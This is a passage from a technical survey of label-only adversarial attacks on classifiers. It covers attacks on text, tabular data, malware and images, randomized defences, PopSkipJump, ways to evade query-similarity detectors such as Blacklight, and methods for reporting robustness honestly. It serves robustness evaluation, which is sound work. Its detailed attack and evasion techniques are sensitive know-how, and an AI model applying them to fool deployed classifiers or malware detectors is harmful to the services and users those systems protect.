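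Guo and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-4o with LBA. The attack succeeded on 71.7% of MR reviews with 50 queries and 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries, but changed about a fifth of the words in each case.

Newer models may resist simple word swaps better. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym substitutions and similar edits "barely move" Jev, a recent model built to make decisions. The attacks in *DecisionRobust* (2026) did change Jev's decisions, and did so more often than repeating the same request eight times. But the paper counted a success if any one of several attacks worked, which is easier than succeeding with a particular kind of edit.

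*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) points out that language models can also return a label that isn't on the list. If a model that should answer "positive" or "negative" returns "mixed", a program that only checks whether the label changed will report a successful attack. As with "don't know" answers, testers have to decide whether to count this as a success.

Tests on commercial services have been small. TextHacker's attack succeeded on 15 of 20 reviews (75%) against Amazon's sentiment service and Maheshwary's attack on 13 (65%), with 2,000 queries each. On 100 short reviews, HQA-Attack changed about 7% of the words to fool Google's service and 6% to fool Alibaba's, with a limit of 350 queries.

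### When the correct answer changes too

Replacing a word with a listed synonym may change the meaning of a sentence. Maheshwary and colleagues show this in one of their successful attacks, on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away. The attack changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second, and the model no longer classifies it as following from the first. The new answer is correct, so the attack hasn't found an error.

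Automatic similarity checks don't reliably catch bad replacements. *OASIS* used a similarity limit of 0.9 but still accepted a text containing the words "coldly are now two signs".

Human readers can better judge how many successful attacks preserve a text's meaning, but the results vary. Maheshwary and colleagues found that 96% of altered IMDB reviews kept their original label. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered reviews, and their labels matched the originals for 90.6% of IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of MR reviews. If the MR sample was typical, LBA's success rate of 93.6% means that about 66% of reviews fooled BERT and kept their original meaning. This estimate may be slightly low because volunteers also mislabel some unaltered reviews.

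Volunteers in the same study gave the original label to 65.2% of the MR reviews altered by HQA-Attack, compared with 87.4% in HQA-Attack's own study. Guo's team allowed the attack 100 queries instead of 1,000, so it probably had to leave more replacements in place. A small query budget can therefore reduce the quality of the adversarial examples without reducing the reported success rate.

### Tables with rules

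HopSkipJump can change table columns that hold continuous numbers, as it does for tree models. Other columns hold categories or whole numbers, or depend on one another.

An interest-free loan of 12,000 repaid over 24 months has a monthly payment of 500. An attack might raise the term to 30.4 months and leave the payment unchanged, producing a row that describes an impossible loan. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) repairs such rows by rounding towards the original value and recalculating dependent columns, which here gives a term of 30 months and a payment of 400. The tester then has to query the classifier with the repaired row, because the repair may have restored the original label.

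The later version of that paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), credits Simonetto and colleagues with making relations between columns part of the attack, and says that no other existing attack on tables supported them. But most methods that respect such rules need more than labels:

- CAPGD follows the model's gradients. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains that it turns each rule into a smooth penalty, so that the gradient also leads away from impossible rows.
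- MOEVA searches without gradients, but one of its goals is to bring the row closer to a wrong answer. It needs a score to measure progress towards that goal.
- *CaFA* (2025) learns the rules from the data and moves each invalid row to a valid one, using a logic solver where necessary. It chooses its changes with gradients, although moving the row back doesn't involve the model at all.

A tester who sees only the classifier's labels could make each proposed table row valid before querying it. Categorical columns may not need a clever search. Three columns with five values each have only 125 combinations, so the tester can try them all before changing any numbers.

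*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision-based attack for tables. The attack ranks the columns by importance and changes the top ones in fixed steps, up to ten times. They report success rates above 90% with few queries, on models ranging from classical classifiers to systems built on language models. The ranking uses SHAP, which estimates each column's contribution to the model's output and usually works from scores. A tester who has only labels should check that the ranking still works and that the altered rows obey the table's rules.

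Small changes are also harder to define than they are for images. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses L2 distance, but notes that nobody had checked the various proposed measures against human judgement. For example, a bank employee who reviews a row may reject a change that is tiny by L2 distance.

### Program files

Malware detectors often convert a file into a list of features. An attack can easily find a list that the detector labels harmless, but there may be no working program with those features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must still do the same thing, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Changing the file to alter one feature can also alter others.

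Checking the features alone isn't enough, because a list of feature values can satisfy every known relation between features and still not correspond to a real file, as *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out. Altering the file directly avoids this problem, but changing a single byte can break a program. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) found that most published attacks still failed to preserve what the program did. Testers could check this by running every altered file in an isolated environment, but that is unrealistic on a large scale, according to the survey.

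These checks lower the reported success rates. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), attacks designed to keep files working got past the proposed defence 29.3% of the time. Counting only files that still worked and passed the structural checks reduced this to 24.9%. That figure isn't specific to label-only attacks, but they face the same checks. Producing a valid file takes most of the work in such a test, while reading the label is easy.

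## Testing classifiers that answer at random

Reading the label is harder when the same input can get different labels. Some defenders cause this on purpose by adding random noise to every input or randomly cropping and resizing each image. Others use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network for each query. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues list causes unrelated to defence, such as an unreliable connection, several models sharing one service, or people giving the answers.

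### How a wrong answer misleads the search

Suppose a two-label classifier returns the wrong label for 5% of queries. HopSkipJump's binary search takes 26 queries for a large photograph, so the chance that all 26 answers are right is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%.

An early error can make the search end far from the boundary, while a late one hardly matters. Suppose the boundary lies 30% of the way from the original to the adversarial input. The first query, at 50%, should get the adversarial label, and the search should continue between 0% and 50%. If the answer is wrong, the search continues between 50% and 100% instead. Every point there is adversarial, so even if all the later answers are right, the search ends at 50%, which is 20 percentage points from the boundary.

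HopSkipJump then sends its probes from that point. The probes are far too short to reach the boundary, so labels differ only where the classifier's random answers are wrong, and the estimated normal direction is meaningless.

Sending each query three times and using the majority label cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises the chance of an error-free search from 26% to 83%. If the original error rate is 10%, the chance with majority labels is only 48%.

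Simon-Gabriel's team tested this remedy on handwritten digits, along with PopSkipJump, their version of HopSkipJump for classifiers that answer at random. They replaced a fixed share of the network's answers with other digits chosen at random. The table shows the median L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels, with the median number of queries in brackets.

| Answers replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
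|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

With 5% of answers replaced, majority voting nearly matched PopSkipJump's distance but took more than twice as many queries. With 10% replaced, majority voting's distance was twice PopSkipJump's.

The Boundary Attack did much worse, with a median distance about 34 times as large when 5% of answers were replaced. Majority voting didn't help. One wrong answer can let the attack's random walk cross to the original's side of the boundary, where correct answers then lead it to reject almost every further move.

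### How PopSkipJump works

PopSkipJump keeps HopSkipJump's overall plan but changes how it finds the boundary and how it probes there. It assumes that along the line being searched, the probability of getting the original label is

p(x) = e + (1 − 2e) · S(s(x − z))

where x is the position on the line and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The attack doesn't know the other three values. The boundary is at z, s sets how abruptly the label changes there, and e is the error rate far from the boundary. Each round has three steps:

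1. The attack gives every combination of z, s and e on a grid the same probability. It sends the query that it expects to be most informative, updates the probabilities, and repeats. It stops when further search queries would save fewer probes than they cost.
2. It moves to the most likely position of the boundary and calculates how many probes it needs there. The aim is an estimate of the normal as accurate as HopSkipJump would get from a classifier without noise.
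3. It sends the probes, estimates the normal and steps along it. HopSkipJump would check that the new point is adversarial, but PopSkipJump skips this check because one random answer proves little.

To see how the first step handles errors, suppose the boundary is equally likely to be at any of ten positions and the error rate is 10%. The answer to a query in the middle indicates that the boundary is in the left half. PopSkipJump raises the probability of each position on the left from 10% to 18% and lowers each on the right to 2%, whereas ordinary binary search would rule out the right half. If the same query then gets the opposite answer, all ten positions return to 10%.

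### How errors increase the number of probes

Without errors, each probe adds about 0.80 on average along the normal direction. If a share e of the answers is wrong, those probes subtract 0.80 instead, so the average falls to 0.80(1 − 2e). The sideways parts are random either way, so they add up to the same length as before. To get an equally accurate estimate, the attack must multiply the number of probes by

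1/(1 − 2e)²

This factor is 1.23 for an error rate of 5% and 1.56 for 10%, so moderate errors add little to the number of probes needed. It grows very quickly as the error rate approaches 50%, reaching 25 at 40%, 100 at 45% and 2,500 at 49%. At exactly 50% the labels carry no information, so no number of probes is enough.

In this formula, e is the rate at which answers switch between success and failure. In the test on digits, this rate was lower than the share of answers replaced, because changing an adversarial image's label to a random other digit gives the original digit only one time in nine. Replacing 5% or 10% of answers produces average error rates of about 2.8% and 5.6%, for which the formula gives factors of 1.12 and 1.27, but PopSkipJump's total queries rose by factors of 1.25 and 1.26. The increases may be so similar because the program apparently allowed for only two error rates,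 0% and 10%.

### Noise at the boundary

Most randomized defences cause errors more often on some inputs than on others. Adding a little noise rarely changes the label of an image far from the decision boundary, but often changes the label of one close to it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per colour value. The noise changed the labels of 2.1% of unaltered images, but of 18.9% of the images that the HopSkipJump attack sent to the classifier.

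HopSkipJump's short probes make this problem worse. If the boundary is flat and the defence adds noise with standard deviation σ to each value, an attack whose probes typically change each value by b needs 1 + (σ/b)² times as many probes as it would without noise. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 1 from the original, HopSkipJump's b is about 0.000006, so noise with σ = 0.01 multiplies the number of probes needed by about 2.9 million.

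PopSkipJump uses much longer probes. On CIFAR-10, their length is 0.185 times the current distance, compared with 1/3,072 for HopSkipJump. This raises b to about 0.0033 and cuts the factor from 2.9 million to 10. Byun's team had considered longer probes but expected them to make the estimates less accurate. Simon-Gabriel's team tried them on networks without noise and found that HopSkipJump performed about as well over a wide range of probe lengths.

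The formula is only a rough guide. For noise of 0.001, it still gives HopSkipJump a factor of about 29,000, yet in Byun's tests the attack succeeded on 81.9% of CIFAR-10 images with that noise and 89.2% without it. This may be partly because the probes are longer early in the attack, when the distance is larger.

### Tests of randomized defences

Random noise can look like a very strong defence when it is tested against attacks that ignore it. Byun's team added noise of 0.01 to the inputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which lowered its accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. With 20,000 queries and an L2 limit of 5, the noise cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 99.6% to 8.4% and Sign-OPT's from 88.0% to 7.2%.

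HopSkipJump was also tested with majority votes on CIFAR-10, again with noise of 0.01. With 200,000 queries, it succeeded on 31.0% of images without voting and 46.6% when it sent each query 20 times. Both are far below the 89.2% it reached with 10,000 queries on the undefended network. When a probe is very short, the answers are split almost evenly, so it takes many repeats to tell which answer is more likely.

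PopSkipJump's results suggest that the noise made the decision boundary harder to find but mostly left it in place. Simon-Gabriel's team ran the attack on 500 digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, against classifiers that used dropout, input noise, or random cropping and resizing. After 32 rounds, the distances between the original and adversarial images were nearly the same as HopSkipJump's on the same networks without randomness. The team concluded that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks.

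At high noise levels, PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries for one image, which would cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each. A defence that forces an attacker to spend this much may be useful even if it doesn't move the decision boundary.

The scoring method also helped the attack. PopSkipJump can end slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, so the researchers used the network's true probabilities to move each result exactly onto the boundary. A tester with only labels would need more queries to make this correction.

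It is also unclear how much each of PopSkipJump's changes contributes. HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries to match PopSkipJump, but the gap was much smaller when HopSkipJump also used the longer probes. In a separate test without noise, HopSkipJump's results for a given total number of queries changed little when it used up to five times as many probes per round. Calculating the number of probes may therefore matter less than making them longer.

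### A weaker result for PopSkipJump

PopSkipJump was much less successful in *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023). With limits of 20,000 queries and an L2 distance of 3 on CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 47% of images without any defence and on 71% with input noise of 0.05. The noise also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 95% to 82%. Random cropping didn't clearly protect the network. The attack failed on 41% of images without cropping and on between 23% and 49% with it, depending on crop size.

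The failures without a defence are suspicious. Chen and colleagues reported that HopSkipJump reached a median distance of only 0.12 after 20,000 queries on the same type of network, a DenseNet-121. An attack of similar strength should rarely fail with a distance limit of 3.

The gap is even larger on ImageNet, where PopSkipJump succeeded on 3% of images with 40,000 queries, a limit of 21 and no defence. Its probes may have been too long. PopSkipJump's published rule sets the probe length by multiplying the current distance to the original image by √d/100, where d is the number of values in the image. The multiplier is 0.28 for a digit but 3.9 for a large photograph, so each probe on a photograph would be almost four times as long as the distance to the original. If Zimmer's team used this rule unchanged, the attack probably probed far beyond the part of the boundary it needed to measure.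 Anyone who uses PopSkipJump on large images should first tune the probe length on a similar network without noise.

Zimmer and colleagues also proposed adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is low, because decision-based attacks have to search near the boundary, while most ordinary images get confident answers. With noise of 0.05 for images below 80% confidence, ordinary accuracy was 94%, and the attack failed on 59% of images, compared with 47% without a defence. They attacked only 100 images, so the difference of 12 percentage points could be partly due to chance.

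A randomised defence would be easy to overlook, because a tester who sends the original photograph 100 times may get the same label every time and conclude that the classifier isn't random. A better test is to find a point near the boundary with a short binary search and send that point repeatedly. Even then, identical answers don't rule out randomness, because the service might store its answers or calculate the noise from the input. Sending slightly different versions of the point can reveal randomness hidden in these ways.

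### The claim that randomness is no barrier

Chen's team wrote in 2019 that stochastic gradients did not stop HopSkipJump, after testing the attack on region-based classification. This defence draws random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each one, and returns the most common label.

Taking a majority vote over many random points removes most of the randomness before the attacker sees the label. If each point has a 45% chance of getting the wrong one of two labels, the majority of 1,000 points is wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 queries. The answers remain unpredictable only in a thin band around the boundary, where the vote is almost tied.

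Even this much randomness made HopSkipJump unstable, so Chen and colleagues had to stop the binary search when the remaining interval was 1% of the line. This takes 7 queries instead of the usual 15 for L2 distance on a digit. With this change and 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of digits with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 93% with an L2 limit of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence.

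The claim was reasonable for random gradients, which were a serious problem for some white-box attacks. But it doesn't extend to random labels, as shown by HopSkipJump's results on digits with 5% of the classifier's answers replaced.

### Later defences

Defences published since PopSkipJump are often tested with attacks that don't allow for noise. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds noise inside the network instead of to the image, and tests this on CIFAR-10 with SignFlip, a decision-based attack that randomly reverses the signs of some changes. A VGG19 network's accuracy under attack rose from 6.4% to 76.5% with internal noise, and to 86.0% with ordinary input noise. SignFlip makes no correction for random labels, so these gains may come more from that weakness in the attack than from a more robust network.

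Some tests also allow the attack too few queries. *PuriDefense* (2024), which randomly varies how it cleans up an image before classifying it, reports accuracy after at most 2,500 queries. Even without noise, PopSkipJump used over 14,000 queries on digits.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) target attackers who read scores. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by the same random positive number can confuse such an attacker, but it doesn't change the labels, so it doesn't affect a decision-based attack.

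A randomized defence also does little against a substitute model, as Byun's team acknowledge, because the substitute has no noise.

### Several models behind one service

A service may split its queries between models, for example while testing a new version. Suppose model A answers 70% of queries and has its boundary at a distance of 2 from the original input, while model B answers the rest and has its boundary at 3. An input at 2.5 gets the adversarial label 70% of the time. A tester who only needs to fool the service on most queries can stop just beyond 2, but one who needs to fool both models has to go beyond 3.

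PopSkipJump's S-shaped curve doesn't describe this case well, because the probability changes in two separate jumps. If the service always sends the same user to the same model, the answers won't look random, but the adversarial example may fail for other users.

Updates to the classifier cause a different problem, because PopSkipJump assumes that repeated answers come from the same probabilities, and an update in the middle of a test changes them. The tester can watch for this by sending a fixed set of inputs at regular intervals, including some close to the boundary. If their labels start to change more often than before, the tester should discard the current boundary estimate and search again, since voting can't correct for queries sent to the old model.

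### Confirming an adversarial example

An attack on a randomized classifier can stop at an input that got the wrong label only by chance. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds randomness to text classifiers. To account for this, it sends each supposed adversarial example to the model five more times and uses the most common label.

Five repeats catch only the clearest mistakes. An input that gets the wrong label 40% of the time has a 32% chance of passing this check, but with 101 repeats the chance falls to about 2%. A tester can save queries by using five repeats during the search and 101 for the final result. They should also test the unaltered input the same number of times, because a noisy classifier sometimes mislabels inputs even without an attack.

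## What a successful or failed attack shows

A confirmed adversarial example, whichever attack found it, puts an upper bound on the distance from the original input to the nearest adversarial example. If an altered photograph that fools the classifier is 0.8 from the original in L2 distance, the nearest adversarial example is at most 0.8 away. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because it shows only that none of the inputs it tried was both adversarial and within the distance limit.

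### Upper and lower bounds

A lower bound requires a proof, such as a certificate, or an exact search like the one for trees. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) note in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that such guarantees are hard to get for large networks or large perturbations, so testers have to rely on attacks. Their attack uses the network's internals but doesn't follow its gradient. It lowered accuracy as much as the standard gradient attacks did, and sometimes significantly more, so some earlier upper bounds, though valid, were too high.

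Accuracy under attack can be bounded in the same way. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples within the limit for 600 of them, and a certificate rules them out for another 120. Accuracy under the best possible attack is then between 12% and 30%, depending on how many of the remaining 180 photographs have adversarial examples within the limit.

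An upper bound's reliability depends on how well the altered input is checked. The tester should save the input in the form the service accepts, send that file, and use it, rather than the numbers in the attack program, to measure the distance. Someone should also confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed.

A failed attack can be evidence of robustness, though it doesn't establish a bound. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an adversarial example exists within the limit, and the attack has a 90% chance of finding one if it does. After a failure, the chance that one exists falls to 9%. If something in the system has cut the attack's detection rate to 10%, the tester learns almost nothing from a failure, because the chance falls only to 47%.

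### Finding the cause of a failure

The table lists the common causes of failure, with a check for each.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or weak attack program | Run it on an undefended copy or a similar ordinary model | It fails there too |
| Too few queries | Plot the smallest distance against queries, then raise the budget | The distance is still falling |
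| Erased probes | Record the probes' labels and try longer probes | Nearly all labels are the same, and longer probes help |
| Random answers | Send one point near the boundary many times | The label varies |
| Bad starting point or local minimum | Restart from several points | The final distances differ widely |
| Attack unsuited to the model | Run an attack of another kind | It finds closer adversarial examples |
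| Detector that compares queries | Send a known adversarial example from a new account | The two accounts get different labels |
| Robust model | Look for a proof or run an exact search | No adversarial example exists within the limit |

If the other checks find nothing, a robust model becomes more likely, but only the last check can establish it.

A flat curve of distance against queries may reflect the limit of the attack rather than of the model. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) doubled the query budgets of two attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both attacks combine queries with substitute models. The success rate of BASES rose only from 13.8% to 14.1%, but that of TREMBA rose from 32.7% to 37.8%, so BASES had levelled off well below what was possible against the same model.

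Testing an attack on an undefended model shows how much of its low success rate on a defended model is due to the attack itself. Liu and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained WideResNet, with up to 1,000 queries per ImageNet photograph.

| Attack | Success on the ordinary network | Success on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
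| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| RayS | 89.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack | 97.5% | 48.5% |
| TtBA | 32.5% | 3.5% |

HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.5% of photographs against the trained network and 20.5% against the ordinary one, so its success rate roughly halved, as did those of RayS, ADBA and DPAttack. A tester with only the 10.5% might conclude instead that the trained network resists attack on about 90% of photographs. The comparison isn't a clean measure of the defence, because the two networks differ in design as well as training. The drop also varied by attack. TtBA, which estimates the boundary's normal as HopSkipJump does, lost nearly nine tenths of its success.

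Detectors can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the decision boundary. Liu's team tested several attacks on the same classifier, protected by Blacklight, a detector that flags a user whose recent queries are too similar to one another. They counted every flagged attack as a failure. HopSkipJump and RayS both had a 0% success rate, and Blacklight flagged them after an average of nine and five queries, respectively. DPAttack succeeded on 24.5% of images. When the team added random noise to its queries, its success rate rose to 43% and the detection rate fell from 76.5% to zero.

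A tester who wants an attack of another kind should choose one that works on a different principle. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT both estimate a direction from random probes, so they may fail for the same reason. A better second attack would be RayS, a substitute model, or a search that restores one feature at a time. HopSkipJump did fool a random forest, so gradient estimation can work on non-differentiable models. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that work without the model's internals, therefore goes too far when it calls gradient estimation "illogical" for such models. But HopSkipJump's distances on large tree ensembles were poor, so a second attack is worth running there.

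### Comparisons with white-box attacks

A tester who has full access to the model can compare a label-only attack with one that uses gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones. If one does better, the guide treats this as strong evidence of gradient masking.

HopSkipJump did better on the adversarially trained digit classifier described earlier, with 11.0% success against 7.4% for the basic iterative method. By the guide's rule, the model's gradients may have been misleading. But Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump reduced the model's accuracy to 87.58%, close to the best white-box results at the time, so the basic iterative method was probably just a weak choice of white-box attack.

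If a photograph counts as safe only when both attacks fail, the attacks' joint success rate is at least 11.0%, and it would be 18.4% if they succeeded on entirely different images. Testers should record results for each image, because they can't tell from the totals alone how much the attacks overlap.

On stronger image networks, the label-only attack, SignFlip, usually succeeds far less often. Djilani and colleagues compared several attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. All three networks in the table had adversarial training. AutoAttack is a standard package of three white-box attacks and Square Attack, which uses the model's scores.

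| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

On the defended ResNet-50, SignFlip found adversarial examples for about a tenth as many photographs as AutoAttack did. Part of this gap comes from SignFlip itself, whose success rate stayed below 40% even on an undefended ResNet-50. A tester who relied on SignFlip would still have reported that the defended network withstood attack on 96% of photographs, when the true figure was at most 56%.

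*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) makes a common argument for AutoAttack, that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the paper's results because Square Attack doesn't use gradients. Square Attack is a reasonable safeguard against complete masking. But in the table, it found only about a third as many adversarial examples on its own as the full package did, so a model with partly masked gradients could still look more robust than it was.

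Models can rank differently against white-box attacks than against other attacks. One model in Djilani's study combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It resisted AutoAttack slightly better than any other model tested, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled the other leading models. Djilani's team suspects that the ordinary network is the cause, since it resembles the substitute models those attacks use.

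### The Clarifai test

The Boundary Attack's results on Clarifai's commercial models are an example of a weak result with several possible causes. One model recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Brendel and colleagues cropped and resized their photographs to 100 by 100 pixels. Clarifai also returned scores, but the attack received only the top name.

Most of the squared perturbations were between 0.001 and 0.01, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.03 to 0.1 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes of only about 0.0003 per value, similar to those needed on ordinary ImageNet networks. Most of the altered images looked almost the same as the originals, although some had slightly visible noise.

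The models may have been more robust than ordinary networks, but the service probably also resized the small images, and it may have rounded their pixel values. A change of 0.0003 is much smaller than one 8-bit step, so rounding could have erased many of the attack's moves, though the results for Shell and SAP mean it can't have erased all of them. The paper has no query counts for this test and no comparison with the same models outside the service, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

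The commercial services that Liu's team attacked in 2026 may be about as robust as the Clarifai models that Brendel's team attacked, even though DPAttack usually needed only about 20 queries. Liu's team let each value change by up to 0.05. Changing every value by that much gives a squared perturbation of 0.05², or 0.0025, which is within the range for most of the Clarifai images. The services may seem weaker because Liu's team stopped at this fixed limit, while Brendel's team looked for the smallest change and compared it with the very small ones they had found on ImageNet networks.

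### Replacing a non-differentiable part

If one component of a model has no gradient, that alone doesn't force a tester who has the model to use a label-only attack. The tester can calculate the gradient with a smooth stand-in for that component, a method Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Suppose a system rounds a pixel to two decimal places and then computes 4r² − 1 from the rounded value r. The label changes when the result is positive, which happens when r is above 0.5. A pixel of 0.412 becomes 0.41. The second step has a slope of 8 × 0.41 = 3.28 there, but the rounding has a slope of 0, so the gradient, which is their product, is 0. BPDA treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. The estimated gradient is then 3.28, so the attack raises the pixel. With steps of 0.05, the pixel goes to 0.462 and then to 0.512.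 The real system rounds this to 0.51, computes 0.04, and changes its label.

The stand-in has to resemble the real component. If the system also inverted the image, turning 0.41 into 0.59, the same stand-in would give a gradient with the wrong sign, and the attack would push the pixel away from the boundary. A failed BPDA attack is therefore no better proof of robustness than a failed label-only attack.

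BPDA has a large advantage when the input is big and the component is simple and followed by a differentiable network. One backward pass gives a slope for all 150,528 values of a large photograph, whereas HopSkipJump needs about 23,400 probes for a rough direction. For example, taking gradients through JPEG compression worked very well in the test described earlier.

The advantage shrinks when the component is random. On region-based classification, HopSkipJump matched a white-box attack, a version of BPDA that takes the gradient at a randomly shifted input. With a random forest behind a binarization step, there is no network to differentiate, so a label-only attack or a search through the trees makes more sense. A label-only attack is also the obvious choice when the tester doesn't have the model or doesn't know which component is causing the problem.

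### How the advice has changed

The 2019 guide recommends using at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, mainly to expose masked gradients. It warns that randomized models defeat the gradient-free attacks available at the time, before PopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues similarly proposed HopSkipJump that year as a first step in testing any new defence.

Some of the guide's other checks need very little work. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied them to a defence called Sabre, whose original evaluation had included no gradient-free or label-only attack. In that evaluation, the model was more accurate after 100 steps of a gradient attack than after a single step of a simpler one. More steps should make an attack stronger, so this suggested that something was wrong. Fixing one line of code broke the defence. The guide also recommends testing the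 system with parts of the defence removed, and adding random noise of the permitted size, which gives a minimum that any real attack should beat.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although the original evaluations had tried to adapt their attacks to the defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adapting attacks to a defence can't be automated. A label-only attack with its default settings is about as automated as a test can be, so by this standard it can only be the start of an evaluation.

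Suya and colleagues argue that a fair comparison gives every attack the same information. ODS-RGF, which uses both scores and substitute models, had looked better than Square Attack, which uses only scores. Suya's team gave Square Attack the same four substitute models by first trying adversarial examples made on them. Square Attack then needed an average of 117 queries, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF.

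If a service returns scores, testing it only with label-only attacks is just as misleading, because it can make the service look far safer than it is. In their targeted tests, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images with 10,000 queries, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded on nearly all of them. Extra information doesn't always help, though. The label-only attack SignFlip mostly beat an attack that Suya's team had designed to use the top score as well as the label.

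They also recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off, and using harder tests, such as targeted attacks and robust models. The success rate of one transfer attack they studied rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. For query attacks, they suggest reporting computing time as well as the number of queries.

Even small cuts to an attack's computation affect the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced AutoAttack's gradient steps from 100 to 40 and left out one of its four attacks. The paper's reported accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. The paper states both changes, so readers can allow for them.

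A result also applies only to the kind of input change tested. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training has held up against adapted attacks, but its protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. A model trained against small L-infinity changes may therefore need a separate test against L2 changes.

### A worked report

Suppose a tester is examining a service that identifies 40 species of mushroom from photographs. Each query returns one label and costs a tenth of a cent. A useful report would include figures like these.

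| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Version 3.1, 4 to 8 May; 50 fixed photographs got the same labels every day |
| Inputs | 200 photographs chosen at random, of which the service labelled 180 correctly |
| What counts as success | Any other species; "not sure" counts as a failure |
| Distance | L-infinity, measured on the saved 8-bit file; main limit 8/255 |
| First attack | RayS on all 180 photographs, 5,000 queries each |
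| Second attack | HopSkipJump on the 63 photographs where RayS failed, five starting points with 5,000 queries each |
| Total cost | 2,475,000 queries, or $2,475 |
| RayS successes by budget | 81 at 500 queries, 99 at 1,000, 112 at 2,500 and 117 at 5,000 |
| Successes of both attacks by limit | 38 at 2/255, 83 at 4/255 and 126 at 8/255 |
| Accuracy under attack | At most 27% at 8/255 |
| Random noise of the same size | Changed 3 of 180 labels |
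| RayS on an ordinary network for the same task | 178 of 180 successes |
| Repeated queries | 20 points near the boundary, sent 100 times each, always got the same label |
| HopSkipJump's probes | Between 41% and 58% got the original label |
| Restarts | The largest final distance was typically 1.3 times the smallest |
| Human check | A mycologist gave the original species for all 126 successful photographs |
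| Lower bound | None |

The 27% is the share of the original 200 photographs (54) that the service labelled correctly and whose labels neither attack changed. Its standard error is about three percentage points. The attack program evidently works, since it fooled the ordinary network almost every time, and the successes are far more frequent than random noise can explain.

More queries would probably have added a few successes. RayS succeeded on only five more photographs between 2,500 and 5,000 queries, but HopSkipJump then succeeded on nine that RayS had missed, so RayS's progress slowed partly because of its own limitations. The probe labels and repeated queries showed no sign of rounding or randomness, and restarts mostly gave consistent results.

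The attack leaves open whether the service can be fooled on the remaining 54 photographs. If the company later let the tester use the model's gradients, and a white-box attack fooled the service on 40 of them, the upper bound would drop from 27% to 7%. The original report would still be correct if it gave the figure as "at most 27%" rather than "27%".
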